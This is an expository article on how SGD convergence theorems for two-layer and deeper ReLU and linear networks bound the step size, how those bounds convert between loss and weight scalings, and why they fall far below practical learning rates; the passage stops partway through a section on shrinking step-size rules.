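# Step sizes for stochastic gradient descent in neural network training: what convergence theorems require and what practice uses

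## Step size, convergence and the units of a bound

Most neural network training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD). A loss function measures how far the network's predictions are from the correct answers on a set of training examples, and training adjusts the network's weights to lower this loss. The gradient of the loss points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the weights change. SGD estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction, and repeats. The step size η, usually called the learning rate in machine learning, is the number that multiplies the gradient in each move. If η is very small, training is needlessly slow, and if it is too large, the loss can grow.

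Many theorems guarantee that SGD trains a neural network if the step size η is small enough. Some give no numerical bound on η, and the bounds in the others tend to be far below the learning rates that practitioners use. The size of this gap depends on the theorem's definition of convergence and its units for η.

### A two-layer network and its update

Much of the theory concerns a network with a single hidden layer. In the version that Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, studied, an input x, a vector of d numbers, produces the output

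f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ σ(wᵣ·x), with r running from 1 to m.

Here m is the width, the number of hidden units. The vector wᵣ holds the incoming weights of unit r, the number aᵣ is its outgoing weight, and σ(z) = max(z, 0) is the ReLU activation (short for rectified linear unit), which has a kink at zero. For N training examples with inputs xᵢ and correct answers yᵢ, the squared loss is

F = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)².

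Du and colleagues draw each wᵣ from a standard Gaussian distribution, set each aᵣ to +1 or −1 at random, and in their main analysis train only the wᵣ. One SGD step picks a random batch of b examples and replaces every wᵣ by

wᵣ − η · (1/√m) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) aᵣ xᵢ 1[wᵣ·xᵢ ≥ 0],

where the sum now runs over the batch only. The last factor equals 1 if unit r is active on example i and 0 if it is not. With b = N the update becomes full-batch gradient descent, the case that Du and colleagues analyse.

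ReLU has no derivative at zero, and the formula treats a unit there as active by convention. In *Improved Overparametrization Bounds for Global Convergence of SGD for Shallow Neural Networks*, Polaczyk and Cyranka (2022) train both layers with SGD and allow any slope between 0 and 1 at zero.

### What "converges" can mean

The weakest conclusion is that the gradient becomes small. For a ReLU network, this may be of very little use. If every hidden unit is inactive on every training example, every indicator in the update is 0, so the gradient vanishes and the weights never change again, while the loss stays at ½ Σᵢ yᵢ².

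A stronger conclusion is that the loss falls below any chosen tolerance ε, which is what someone training a network wants. Du and colleagues prove this for sufficiently wide networks, as do Polaczyk and Cyranka.

The loss can converge even when the weights do not. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is positive at every finite setting of the weights, so if it tends to zero, the weights must grow without bound. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) treats an intermediate case, in which the weights keep moving but certain statistics of the trained network converge in distribution.

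The convergence guarantee depends on what one assumes about the loss. The table gives the rates after k steps that Weissmann (2026) derives in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, using a suitable constant step size for full-batch descent and a decreasing one for SGD. All four rows assume a smooth loss, as defined below. A strongly convex loss curves upwards at least as fast as some fixed quadratic. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition is weaker and requires only that the squared gradient norm be at least a fixed positive multiple of the difference between the current loss and its minimum.

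| Further assumption | What shrinks | Full-batch descent | SGD, in expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Smallest squared gradient so far | 1/k | log(k)/√k |
| Convex | Loss above its minimum (for SGD, at averaged weights) | 1/k | log(k)/√k |
| Polyak–Łojasiewicz | Loss above its minimum | ρᵏ, with ρ < 1 | 1/k |
| Strongly convex | Squared distance to the best weights | ρᵏ, with ρ < 1 | 1/k |

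Neural network losses are not convex, so only the first row could apply unless more is proved about the loss. Proofs that wide networks reach low training loss have to show that a condition like the one in the third row holds near the starting weights.

A qualitative guarantee shows that some positive step size works but gives no way to compute it. Polaczyk and Cyranka describe their theorem as qualitative. They prove that, for some threshold η₀ between 0 and 1, almost every η below η₀ brings the loss under ε with high probability. A quantitative guarantee gives an admissible η in terms of the data, the network and the starting point. For ReLU networks, Polaczyk and Cyranka knew of no quantitative bound better than order 1/N², which they call far from the learning rates used in practice.

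### The descent inequality

The classical source of a numerical condition is a bound on how much one step can change the loss. Write θ for all the trained weights together, and suppose that the gradient cannot change faster than at some rate L:

‖∇F(θ) − ∇F(θ′)‖ ≤ L‖θ − θ′‖ for all θ and θ′.

L is the smoothness constant. Now move the weights from θ to θ + v along a straight line. The slope of the loss along the line starts at v·∇F(θ), and after a fraction t of the move it has risen by at most tL‖v‖². Integrating over t from 0 to 1 gives

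F(θ + v) ≤ F(θ) + v·∇F(θ) + (L/2)‖v‖².

For a gradient step, v = −η∇F(θ), and the bound becomes

F(θ − η∇F(θ)) ≤ F(θ) − η(1 − Lη/2)‖∇F(θ)‖².

The bracket is positive exactly when η < 2/L. Below that value, full-batch gradient descent lowers the loss at every step until the gradient is zero. The guaranteed decrease is largest at η = 1/L, where it equals ‖∇F(θ)‖²/(2L).

Over K steps, the loss can fall by at most F(θ₀) − F*, the starting loss minus the lowest possible loss. So the smallest squared gradient norm over those steps is at most (F(θ₀) − F*) / (Kη(1 − Lη/2)). Smoothness alone guarantees only this weakest form of convergence. Many theorems require η ≤ 1/L instead of η < 2/L. Weissmann notes that for convex losses the stricter condition only simplifies the proof, because the 1/k rate holds for all η < 2/L, with a constant that worsens as η approaches 2/L.

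SGD replaces the gradient by an estimate that is correct on average and has some variance, say at most σ². The squared length of the estimate then averages at most ‖∇F(θ)‖² + σ², and an extra term appears. In the form that Emmanouilidis, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SGD with Large Learning Rates*, quote, the expected loss after one step is at most

F(θ) − η(1 − Lη/2)‖∇F(θ)‖² + Lη²σ²/2.

The middle term fades as the gradient shrinks, but the noise term does not. For a fixed η ≤ 1/L, a theorem in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) implies that the average squared gradient over K steps is at most

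2(F(θ₀) − F*)/(Kη) + ηLσ².

The second part is a noise floor, which further training at the same η does not remove from the bound. Halving η halves the floor and doubles the first part, which is why it is common to start with a large step and cut it when progress stalls. A "small enough" η for SGD may therefore have to meet two separate limits, one that depends on L and keeps the steps stable, and one that depends on ε and keeps the floor below the desired accuracy.

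The second requirement can disappear if the network is large enough to fit every training example exactly. At such a solution each residual f(xᵢ) − yᵢ is zero, so every batch gradient is zero and there is no noise. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* covers the case in which the variance is at most M times the squared gradient norm. The floor then disappears, but the largest permitted step drops from 1/L to 1/(L(1 + M)). Averaging over a batch of b examples divides M by b, so a larger batch raises the permitted step, though never past 1/L.

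*An SGD Progress Theorem* (McAllester, 2017) guarantees progress with high probability instead of on average. It bounds the error of the batch gradient by γ/√b, where b is the batch size and γ depends on how much the gradients of single examples vary. If the batch gradient has length G, the step size that guarantees the most progress is (1/L)(1 − γ/(G√b)). Choosing b to get the most guaranteed progress per example then gives η = 1/(2L). McAllester warns that guaranteed progress at each step is probably the wrong goal if SGD works partly by exploring.

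All of these conditions require a finite L, but the ReLU network above has no finite L because its gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off.

### Where the threshold 2/λ comes from

On a quadratic loss the condition η < 2/L is exact, as an example with one weight shows. If F(w) = ½λw² with λ = 20, then L = λ, the gradient is 20w, and each step multiplies w by 1 − 20η. At η = 0.05 the factor is 0, and a single step reaches the minimum. At η = 0.09 it is −0.8, so each step crosses the minimum but lands closer to it. At η = 2/λ = 0.1 it is −1, and the weight alternates between w and −w forever. At η = 0.11 it is −1.2, and each step lands further from the minimum.

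Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, illustrate the threshold with a quadratic in two weights, one direction having curvature 20 and the other curvature 1. They run it at 0.09 and 0.11. The two directions evolve independently, so the arithmetic is the same as before:

| η | Factor per step, curvature 20 | Error left after 10 steps | Factor per step, curvature 1 | Error left after 10 steps |
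|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.09 | −0.8 | 11% | 0.91 | 39% |
| 0.11 | −1.2 | 619% | 0.89 | 31% |

The steepest direction limits how large η can be, while progress along the flattest direction determines how long training takes. Of the three steps, the one that is perfect for the steep direction is the slowest in the flat one. A step far below the threshold therefore slows training, which is why people training networks push η upwards.

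For a general loss, the counterpart of λ is the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives at the current weights. The stability threshold for the step size is 2 divided by the sharpness, so it changes during training. If a smoothness constant L exists, the sharpness never exceeds it, and 2/L is the worst-case threshold over all weights. A step size η above the stability threshold causes divergence on a quadratic, but not necessarily on a network. Cohen and colleagues observed that full-batch training kept lowering the loss over long stretches with the sharpness at about 2/η.

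### Converting one step size into another

In the update θ − η∇F(θ), the gradient has units of loss per unit of weight. The step η∇F(θ) must have units of weight, so η has units of weight squared per unit of loss. Rescaling the loss or the weights therefore changes the numerical value of η, even if the training run is identical step for step.

Du and colleagues and Polaczyk and Cyranka both sum the loss over the N training examples, whereas practitioners usually average it. The gradient of the summed loss is N times that of the mean loss, so a step size of η on the sum is equivalent to Nη on the mean. A bound of 1/N² for the summed loss is therefore a bound of 1/N for the mean loss. With N = 50,000, this changes the bound from 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 2 × 10⁻⁵. The converted bound is still small, but much of its apparent gap from practical step sizes came from summing the loss instead of averaging it.

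Polaczyk and Cyranka sum the gradient over the batch without dividing by b, so their η corresponds to a step size of bη, not Nη, in the usual update, which averages over the batch. If a bound of 1/N² applied in their convention, it would become b/N² in the usual one, about 5 × 10⁻⁸ for a batch of 128. The scaling of the loss also changes the equivalent step, by smaller factors. Dropping the ½ from the squared loss halves it, and averaging over K outputs instead of summing multiplies it by K.

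Rescaling the weights changes the equivalent step size by the square of the scaling factor. Suppose θ = cφ, and we train φ instead of θ. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to φ is c times the gradient with respect to θ. A step size of η on φ therefore moves φ by −ηc∇F(θ) and θ by −ηc²∇F(θ), so the equivalent step size on θ is c²η. In the quadratic example, substituting w = 0.1φ turns the loss ½ · 20w² into ½ · 0.2φ². The threshold for φ is 2/0.2 = 10, a hundred times the threshold for w, which is 2/20 = 0.1.

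Under this rule, converting a step size between two common parameterisations depends on the network's width, m. In the one that the survey *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) calls standard, the outgoing weights start with variance 1/m and their sum is not rescaled. In the NTK parameterisation, named after the neural tangent kernel, a tool for studying very wide networks, the weights start with variance 1 and the sum is multiplied by 1/√m. The two networks compute the same function, with c = 1/√m, so a step size of η₀ in the NTK form is equivalent to η₀/m in the standard form. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) gives the same conversion.

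Strictly, the factor differs between layers. *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization* (2025) derives step sizes of η₀/d for the first layer, η₀/m for later layers of weights and η₀ for the biases. Using η₀/m throughout would leave the first layer and the biases effectively untrained in a very wide network. The factor greatly changes the reported learning rates. In an experiment in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), networks of width 500 and 10,000 both train at a learning rate of 1.0. For weights between hidden layers, this rate is equivalent in standard units to 0.002 at width 500 and 0.0001 at width 10,000.

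Some authors put 1/m in front of the sum instead of 1/√m. Each unit's gradient then has a factor of 1/m, and so does its contribution to the output. Summed over m units, one step changes the output by an amount of order η/m. Emmanouilidis and colleagues use this scaling for their two-layer networks and run SGD with step size mη, which cancels the dependence on width.

Rescaling the inputs also changes the step size. Polaczyk and Cyranka point out that inputs of length 1 with initial weights of variance 1 correspond exactly to inputs of length √d with initial weights of variance 1/d. By the c² rule, the step sizes in the two set-ups differ by a factor of d, which is 3,072 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. All these conversions are exact only if one rescales the starting weights as well, because two networks with the same formula but different initial variances are different training problems.

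SGD with momentum usually keeps a running sum v, replaces it at each step with βv + g, where g is the new gradient, and moves the weights by −ηv. If g stays roughly constant, v approaches g/(1 − β), so the long-run step size is η/(1 − β), which is ten times η at β = 0.9 and a hundred times η at β = 0.99. Some implementations multiply g by 1 − β first, which removes this factor. *Predicting Training Time Without Training* (2020) derives the factor and warns that it may not hold when β and η are large, because the gradient then changes before v gets close to g/(1 − β).

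Experiments agree with that limit. In *When and Why Momentum Accelerates SGD* (2023), runs with different β and the same effective rate perform almost identically while that rate is small, but beyond some threshold the runs with low β perform worse. *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* (2025) reports similar loss curves at equal effective rates for LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, particularly after the early phase of training.

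Momentum changes the stability limit by a different factor than it changes the effective rate. Cohen and colleagues show that, on a quadratic, gradient descent with this kind of momentum diverges once the curvature exceeds (2 + 2β)/η. For curvature λ = 20 and β = 0.9, the largest stable η is 0.19, against 0.1 without momentum, and the effective rate at that limit is 1.9. Nesterov's variant, which evaluates the gradient at a point further ahead, has a lower limit of about 0.068. Anyone comparing a recipe that uses momentum with a bound for plain SGD therefore has to decide whether to compare speed or stability.

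No single factor converts the learning rate of Adam, a widely used variant of SGD, into an equivalent SGD step size. Adam builds on AdaGrad, which, in the simple form that Weissmann gives, divides a fixed number by the square root of the accumulated squared gradients. Adam does this separately for each weight, using a running average of recent squared gradients instead. Multiplying the loss by N multiplies both the gradient and the divisor by N, so the step hardly changes. Adam's learning rate therefore has units of weight, whereas SGD's has units of weight squared per unit of loss. The equivalent SGD step size differs between weights and changes throughout training, so an Adam learning rate of 0.001 cannot be compared with a bound of 1/N.

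## Theorems that promise convergence for small enough steps

Many proofs that small steps suffice start from the gradient flow, the continuous path that full-batch gradient descent approaches as the step size η tends to zero. Along this path, the weights θ(t) move with velocity −∇F(θ(t)). A step of size η covers η units of time, so reaching time T takes T/η steps. The loss cannot rise along the flow, however sharply the loss curves, so analyzing the flow requires no step-size condition. These proofs first show that the flow reaches a low loss, and then that SGD with a small η stays close enough to the flow to reach a low loss too.

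Polaczyk and Cyranka prove their theorem on two-layer ReLU networks this way, and their proof shows exactly where the step size stops being a specific number.

### The flow on a loss with kinks

Gradient flow needs a gradient at every point, which a ReLU network lacks at its kinks. Polaczyk and Cyranka therefore replace the gradient by the Clarke subdifferential ∂F(θ). To form this set, one approaches θ through points where the gradient exists, collects all the limits that the gradient can have, and adds all weighted averages of them. For ReLU itself at zero, the limits are 0 and 1, and the set is the interval from 0 to 1. The flow becomes a differential inclusion,

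θ′(t) ∈ −∂F(θ(t)) for almost every t.

Where the loss is smooth, the set contains only the gradient, and the inclusion is ordinary gradient flow. At a kink, the velocity may be any member of the set, so several paths may start from the same point, and the convergence result covers all of them.

The loss falls along these paths for the following reason. Let H be the N by m matrix of hidden-unit outputs, with one row per training example, and let α be the smallest singular value of its transpose. The gradient with respect to the outgoing weights is Hᵀ times the vector of residuals, so its squared length is at least α² Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², which is 2α²F. Along the flow the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the full gradient, and hence

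dF/dt ≤ −2α²F.

This is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition again, and if α stayed above some positive value, the loss would fall exponentially.

But α changes as the hidden weights W move. It can drop by at most ‖X‖ · ‖W(t) − W(0)‖, where X is the matrix of training inputs. The weights move only while the loss is above zero, so a fast fall in the loss limits their movement. This keeps α large, which keeps the loss falling fast. Polaczyk and Cyranka express this feedback as a differential inequality for the time integral of √F. Its solutions stay bounded if α is large enough at the start compared with the initial loss, the initial weights and ‖X‖. The change from bounded to exploding solutions is abrupt. Both kinds appear in a numerical illustration where α varies only between 2.042 and 2.045 and the other constants are fixed.

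A wide random network satisfies the condition. Polaczyk and Cyranka assume random inputs of length √d whose coordinates have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, with d no larger than N and at least some fixed power of N. With initial weights of variance 1/d in the first layer and 1/m in the second, α² is at least of order m with high probability. A width of order N^1.25, up to logarithmic factors, is then enough for

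F(θ(t)) ≤ F(θ(0)) e^(−cmt) for all t ≥ 0.

The best earlier result for training both layers of such a network required a width of order N². For N = 50,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, the newer result lowers this from 2.5 billion hidden units to about 750,000.

### From the flow to SGD

Polaczyk and Cyranka base the second half of the proof on a theorem from *Convergence of constant step stochastic gradient descent for non-smooth non-convex functions* (Bianchi, Hachem and Schechtman, 2021). The theorem concerns the path formed by joining successive SGD weights with straight lines, where each step takes time η. For any fixed time horizon, tolerance and bounded set of starting points, it implies that the probability of this path straying from every solution of the differential inclusion by more than the tolerance tends to zero as η tends to zero.

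Polaczyk and Cyranka then choose the horizon and the tolerance. They make the horizon long enough for the flow to bring the loss down to ε/2. If G is the largest gradient in the region where the flow stays, a distance of ε/(2G) between SGD and the flow changes the loss by at most another ε/2, so they set the tolerance to ε/(2G). (The theorem also requires gradients that grow no faster than linearly in the weights, a condition that the squared loss of a two-layer network violates. They therefore alter the loss far from the flow, where the change does not affect the argument.) These choices give the threshold η₀ of their theorem for any desired confidence.

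The theorem covers almost every η below η₀, rather than every η, because of the kinks. Bianchi and colleagues give an example with one weight x and two equally likely batches. The loss on the first batch is 2x for x ≤ 0 and zero otherwise, and on the second it is 2x for x ≥ 0 and zero otherwise. The average loss is x, with slope 1 everywhere, but if x starts at 0 and the software sets both derivatives to 0 there, SGD never moves. A random start drawn from a continuous distribution avoids such points with probability one, and usually so do all later weights. A few exceptional step sizes remove this randomness. On the loss ½x², for instance, η = 1 sends every start to exactly 0. Such values of η have total length zero for the networks considered here, so they matter much more in the proof than in training.

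### Where the number is lost

The theorem of Bianchi and colleagues guarantees that p(η), the probability that SGD with step size η strays too far from the flow, tends to zero as η does, but it gives no rate. Both p(η) = 10η and p(η) = 10¹²η (capped at 1) are compatible with it. Keeping p below 5% requires η below 0.005 in the first case and below 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ in the second. The proof therefore can't yield a numerical bound on η, however precise its other half is.

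The proof fixes the data, ε, the confidence level and the batch size before η₀, so η₀ may depend on all of them. A step size that works for ε = 0.1 on one data set may not work for ε = 0.01 on the same data, or for ε = 0.1 on another data set of the same size.

Polaczyk and Cyranka do give a formula for the number of steps. With the initial variances above, the loss falls below ε within

k* ≤ 1 + (N/(ηb)) · log(C N log(N)/ε) / (cm)

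steps. The factor N/b appears because their summed batch gradient is on average b/N of the full gradient. But the formula contains 1/η, so nobody can compute k* without first knowing an admissible η. The constants C and c have no stated values either.

Polaczyk and Cyranka call this a linear rate, meaning that the number of steps grows only like log(1/ε). That is correct for a fixed η, but η has to stay below η₀, which may shrink as ε does. The theorem does not rule out an η₀ proportional to ε, in which case the number of steps would grow like (1/ε) log(1/ε) and convergence would be far slower than linear.

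### Why a rate might not help

Proving how fast SGD approaches gradient flow might repair the theorem. Such a rate has long been known for full-batch gradient descent on smooth losses. Gradient descent is Euler's method, the simplest numerical scheme for differential equations, applied to gradient flow. *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks* (Elkabetz and Cohen, 2021) uses the standard error analysis of that method.

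Suppose that the loss has smoothness constant L and that its gradient is never longer than G. During one step, gradient descent keeps its initial velocity while the flow's velocity changes. After time s the flow has moved by at most Gs, so the two velocities differ by at most LGs, and over the whole step the two paths part by at most LGη²/2. Any gap left over from earlier steps grows by a factor of at most 1 + ηL, because the gradients at two points differ by at most L times their distance. Adding up these contributions over T/η steps gives

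distance at time T ≤ (ηG/2)((1 + ηL)^(T/η) − 1) ≤ (ηG/2)(e^(LT) − 1).

With L = 20, G = 1 and T = 1, the bound guarantees an error within a tolerance of 0.01 for η up to 0.02/(e²⁰ − 1), which is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. The threshold 2/L is 0.1, more than two billion times larger. Training for one unit of time takes ten steps at η = 0.1 and 24 billion at 4 × 10⁻¹¹. In 32-bit arithmetic, steps this small would leave a weight close to 1 unchanged, because it cannot change by less than about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Doubling the training time to T = 2 lowers the largest guaranteed step size to about 10⁻¹⁹.

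This is far too pessimistic for many losses. On the earlier quadratic ½ · 20w², started at w = 0.05 so that the gradient is 1, gradient descent with η = 0.03 is never further than 0.0075 from the flow at the end of any step, well within the tolerance. The flow on a convex loss pulls neighbouring paths together, so early errors fade instead of growing. But errors do grow exponentially near the top of a ridge with curvature −20, where the flow drives neighbouring paths apart and multiplies any small gap by e²⁰, about 485 million, in one unit of time.

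Elkabetz and Cohen make this distinction precise. In their bound, the exponent contains only the strongest downward curvature near the flow's path, μ, which is minus the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives. If μ is constant and both paths start at the same point, gradient descent stays within a distance τ of the flow up to time T whenever

η < τμ / (LG(e^(μT) − 1)),

which becomes τ/(LGT) at μ = 0. The table applies this to the same example, with L = 20, G = 1 and τ = 0.01. (The first entry is half the earlier figure because their theorem uses a slightly cruder estimate of the error in each step.)

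| Strongest downward curvature, μ | Admissible η for T = 1 | Admissible η for T = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 5 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0 (convex) | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |

On a strongly convex loss, a single η works for all T.

Neural network losses are not convex, and with three or more layers their downward curvature has no limit. Multiplying one layer's weights by 1,000 and dividing another's by 1,000 doesn't change the function that a ReLU or linear network computes, but with suitable choices it can make the curvature as negative as one likes. Elkabetz and Cohen show that gradient flow avoids such places if it starts near zero, because it keeps the sizes of the layers balanced. The downward part of the curvature is proportional to both the size of the weights and the slope of the loss with respect to the network's predictions. So μ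 starts slightly positive, because the weights are small, and tends to zero if training succeeds, because the slope is small near a perfect fit.

For deep linear networks, which have no activation function, this suffices for a full proof. Elkabetz and Cohen convert a known analysis of the flow into a guarantee that gradient descent reaches a global minimum from almost every random start near zero, in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the data and the desired accuracy. For ReLU networks, their curvature bounds hold only between kinks, and Elkabetz and Cohen know of no version of the error analysis for differential inclusions. Polaczyk and Cyranka argue that studying a single smooth region does not avoid this problem, since the set of active units in their experiments kept changing until late in training. An explicit rate for the ReLU theorem would therefore need new mathematics,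 and would be useful only if that mathematics also avoided the exponential.

Training does not require gradient descent to stay close to the flow. On the quadratic with curvature 20, a step of 0.09 moves the weight across the minimum every time, which the flow never does, and gradient descent still converges. A bound on η that comes from tracking the flow may be small only because it guarantees this unnecessary closeness.

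### Schedules that shrink

An older body of theory lets the step size decrease during training. Its usual assumptions, named after the statisticians Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro, are that the steps η₁, η₂, … are positive and satisfy

Σₖ ηₖ = ∞ and Σₖ ηₖ² < ∞.

The first condition lets the weights travel any distance, so shrinking steps alone cannot make them get stuck. The second keeps the accumulated noise finite, because a step of size ηₖ adds noise with variance proportional to ηₖ². The schedule ηₖ = c/k satisfies both for any c > 0.

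Majewski, Miasojedow and Moulines (2018), in *Analysis of nonsmooth stochastic approximation*, extend this theory to losses with kinks. They require only that the steps tend to zero and have an infinite sum, and that the noise, weighted by the steps, has a finite sum. The SGD path then follows solutions of the differential inclusion ever more closely, and under further conditions the weights approach the points where a solution can stay constant. These results also assume that the weights stay in a bounded region, unless the algorithm projects them back into one.

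Bianchi and colleagues point out that Majewski and colleagues consider only functions that are regular in Clarke's sense, which excludes even −|x|. A ReLU unit with a negative outgoing weight can produce this kind of downward kink. *Stochastic subgradient method converges on tame functions* (Davis and colleagues, 2020) covers these cases. Roughly, a tame function is one whose domain splits into finitely many smooth pieces that fit together well. Polynomials, exponentials, logarithms, maxima and their compositions are all tame, and these compositions include the usual losses of ReLU networks.

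The Robbins–Monro conditions don't restrict the absolute size of the steps. If a schedule satisfies them, so does the same schedule multiplied by a thousand or divided by a million. The schedule would also still satisfy them if its first million steps were replaced by arbitrary positive numbers, because both conditions depend only on the tail of the sequence.

This freedom allows schedules that converge but are of no use. On the quadratic ½ · 20w², the schedule c/k converges and satisfies every condition with either c = 1 or c = 0.001. Step k multiplies the weight by 1 − 20c/k. With c = 1, the first factors are −19, −9 and −5.7, and after nine steps the weight is 92,378 times as large as at the start. The steps become small enough only after that, and step 20 happens to land exactly on the minimum. With c = 0.001, the weight shrinks from the first step but takes about 6 × 10¹⁴ steps to fall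 by half.

On a network, the large-c schedule is wasteful and can also make the loss explode before the steps have shrunk, because a network's curvature can grow with its weights. On the quadratic, SGD can recover from an early excursion because the curvature is the same everywhere. The theorems rule out such an explosion only by assuming that the weights stay bounded. Even when all the assumptions hold, the conclusion is weak, because a network whose hidden units are all inactive is also a resting point.

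### When the steps do not shrink

If the step size stays constant, the weights usually keep moving. *Non-convergence of Adam and other adaptive stochastic gradient descent optimization methods* (Dereich, Graeber and Jentzen, 2024) gives a simple example for SGD, in which the loss is the squared distance ‖θ − x‖² between the weights θ and a random data point x. The weights do not converge in mean square to any fixed point if ηₖ²/bₖ does not tend to zero, where ηₖ is the step size and bₖ is the batch size at step k.

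The reason is that each update replaces θ with (1 − 2η)θ + 2ηx̄, where x̄ is the mean of the batch. However close θ is to the best value, the next batch adds noise with variance 4η²s²/b, where s² is the variance of the data. At a constant η below 1, the variance of the weights settles at ηs²/(b(1 − η)). For s² = 1 and b = 1, this is 0.11 at η = 0.1 and 0.010 at η = 0.01. Raising the batch size to 100 at η = 0.1 reduces it to 0.0011. The condition on ηₖ²/bₖ therefore allows a second way to make the weights settle, by keeping the step constant and letting the batches grow.

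Their main results extend this to Adam and similar methods, whose rescaling of the gradients does not shrink the steps by itself. On the same quadratic with bounded data, Adam's weights fail to converge in mean square, even to a random limit. The same holds for Adam on deep networks trained with the squared loss if the activation function has a continuous derivative (which excludes ReLU) and no setting of the weights brings the expected loss to zero.

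Because of that last proviso, there is no conflict with Polaczyk and Cyranka's theorem, which uses a constant step. Their networks can fit every training example exactly, so the noise can vanish. Their theorem also guarantees less, because the loss has to fall below ε only once and the weights may keep moving afterwards. The theorems of Dereich and colleagues concern only the weights, and a network whose weights never settle but stay in a small region may still have an acceptable loss. For a constant η, Bianchi and colleagues prove, under additional stability assumptions, that in the long run the weights are close to a critical point with a probability that tends to one as η tends to zero. Again, the theorem gives no rate.

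### Explicit conditions for special problems

It would be wrong to conclude that convergence proofs for SGD on ReLU networks can never produce a number. Jentzen and Riekert (2021), in *A proof of convergence for stochastic gradient descent*, give one for networks with one hidden layer of any width, with biases, and with all weights trained. The catch is the task: the network has to learn to output the same constant ξ for every input. If the inputs have d coordinates between a and b, every step has to satisfy

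ηₖ ≤ 1 / (18 M⁵ (1 + ‖θ₀‖)²), where M is the largest of |ξ|, |a|, |b| and d,

and the steps must have an infinite sum. Everything on the right-hand side is available before training starts. The expected squared error then tends to zero with probability one, and the steps need not shrink.

The proof relies on the quantity V(θ) = ‖θ‖² + (c − 2ξ)², where c is the output bias. Because each hidden unit's contribution is a product of an outgoing weight and a ReLU term, θ · ∇f(x) = 2f(x) − c, and a short calculation gives

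∇V · ∇f(x) = 4(f(x) − ξ).

The loss on a batch, F_b, is the mean of (f(x) − ξ)², so the product of ∇V with the batch gradient is exactly 8F_b, which is never negative. Since V is quadratic, one can also control the second-order term. If all inputs have length at most ρ, one SGD step changes V by at most

−8ηF_b (1 − η(1 + (1 + ρ²)‖θ‖²)).

Because ‖θ‖² never exceeds V, no batch increases V if the step size is below 1/(1 + (1 + ρ²)V(θ₀)), so there is no noise to average out. V cannot become negative, so the sum of the losses, each multiplied by its step size, is finite. With a constant step size, the expected loss therefore converges to zero.

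The argument works only if the correct answer is constant. If the answer y(x) varies with the input, the square (f(x) − ξ)² becomes the product (f(x) − ξ)(f(x) − y(x)), which can be negative, so V may rise.

The published condition is much stricter than the calculation behind it requires. The table compares the two for ξ = 1, inputs between 0 and 1, ‖θ₀‖ = 9 and an initial output bias of zero. The values apply to the mean loss without the factor ½.

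| Input dimension, d | Published limit on η | Limit from the decrease of V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10⁻³ |
| 10 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 × 10⁻³ |
| 784 (a 28 by 28 grey image) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

In 784 dimensions the difference is nearly thirteen orders of magnitude, and most of it comes from the factor M⁵, a convenient upper bound on products such as d · b² · ξ². An explicit bound can therefore be tiny because it was simplified to give a short formula, and its size is then no evidence of how small the steps have to be.

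*Convergence proof for stochastic gradient descent* (Hutzenthaler, Jentzen and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to ReLU networks with any number of hidden layers, though the target must still be constant. The expected loss again tends to zero, and the limit on the step sizes depends on the size of the starting weights, the architecture and the target's constant value.

*Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks* (Nguegnang, Bah and colleagues, October 2026) drops that restriction and allows arbitrary data, but it covers only deep linear networks, which have no activation function. For the sake of the proof, Nguegnang and colleagues add a penalty λ(½‖θ‖²)^β to the mean squared loss, where β is at least the number of layers. Far from the origin, the penalty outweighs the data and pulls the weights back, so they can prove that the weights stay bounded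 instead of assuming it. They write that the problem is still open without the penalty.

Their step sizes combine an explicit ceiling with a shrinking schedule:

ηₖ = bₖ / (βλ(½R²)^(β−1)).

In this formula bₖ is a sequence between 0 and 1 that satisfies the Robbins–Monro conditions, not a batch size. R is the larger of ‖θ₀‖ and a radius computable from the data, the depth, λ and β. The ceiling limits the absolute size of the steps, which the Robbins–Monro conditions do not. With probability one, the weights never leave the ball of radius R, the loss converges and the gradient tends to zero. The limit may be any critical point, including the useless one where all weights are zero.

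In the experiments by Nguegnang and colleagues, with 300 data points in 70 dimensions, the reported constants imply a ceiling on the first step of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ for a network of three layers and 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ for one of four. They also tried the schedule 0.9/(1 + k)^0.4, which the theorem does not cover because the squared steps have an infinite sum. Its first step is 30,000 times the ceiling at depth three and 75 million times the ceiling at depth four. The weights still stayed bounded, which they took as a sign that their bound is not tight. However, these runs also used β = 2, which the theorem does not allow at these depths. With β = 2 the penalty grows like the fourth power of the weights, rather than the tenth power as with β = 5, the value used in the three-layer runs that obey the theorem. The large steps were therefore tested on a loss that grows much more slowly, so the comparison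 gives little evidence about how loose the original ceiling is.

Better evidence comes from a second rule in the same paper, which the theorem does cover. It replaces the fixed R by the current size of the weights and caps the result at a constant of the user's choice:

ηₖ = bₖ · min{1/(βλ(½‖θₖ‖²)^(β−1)), D}.

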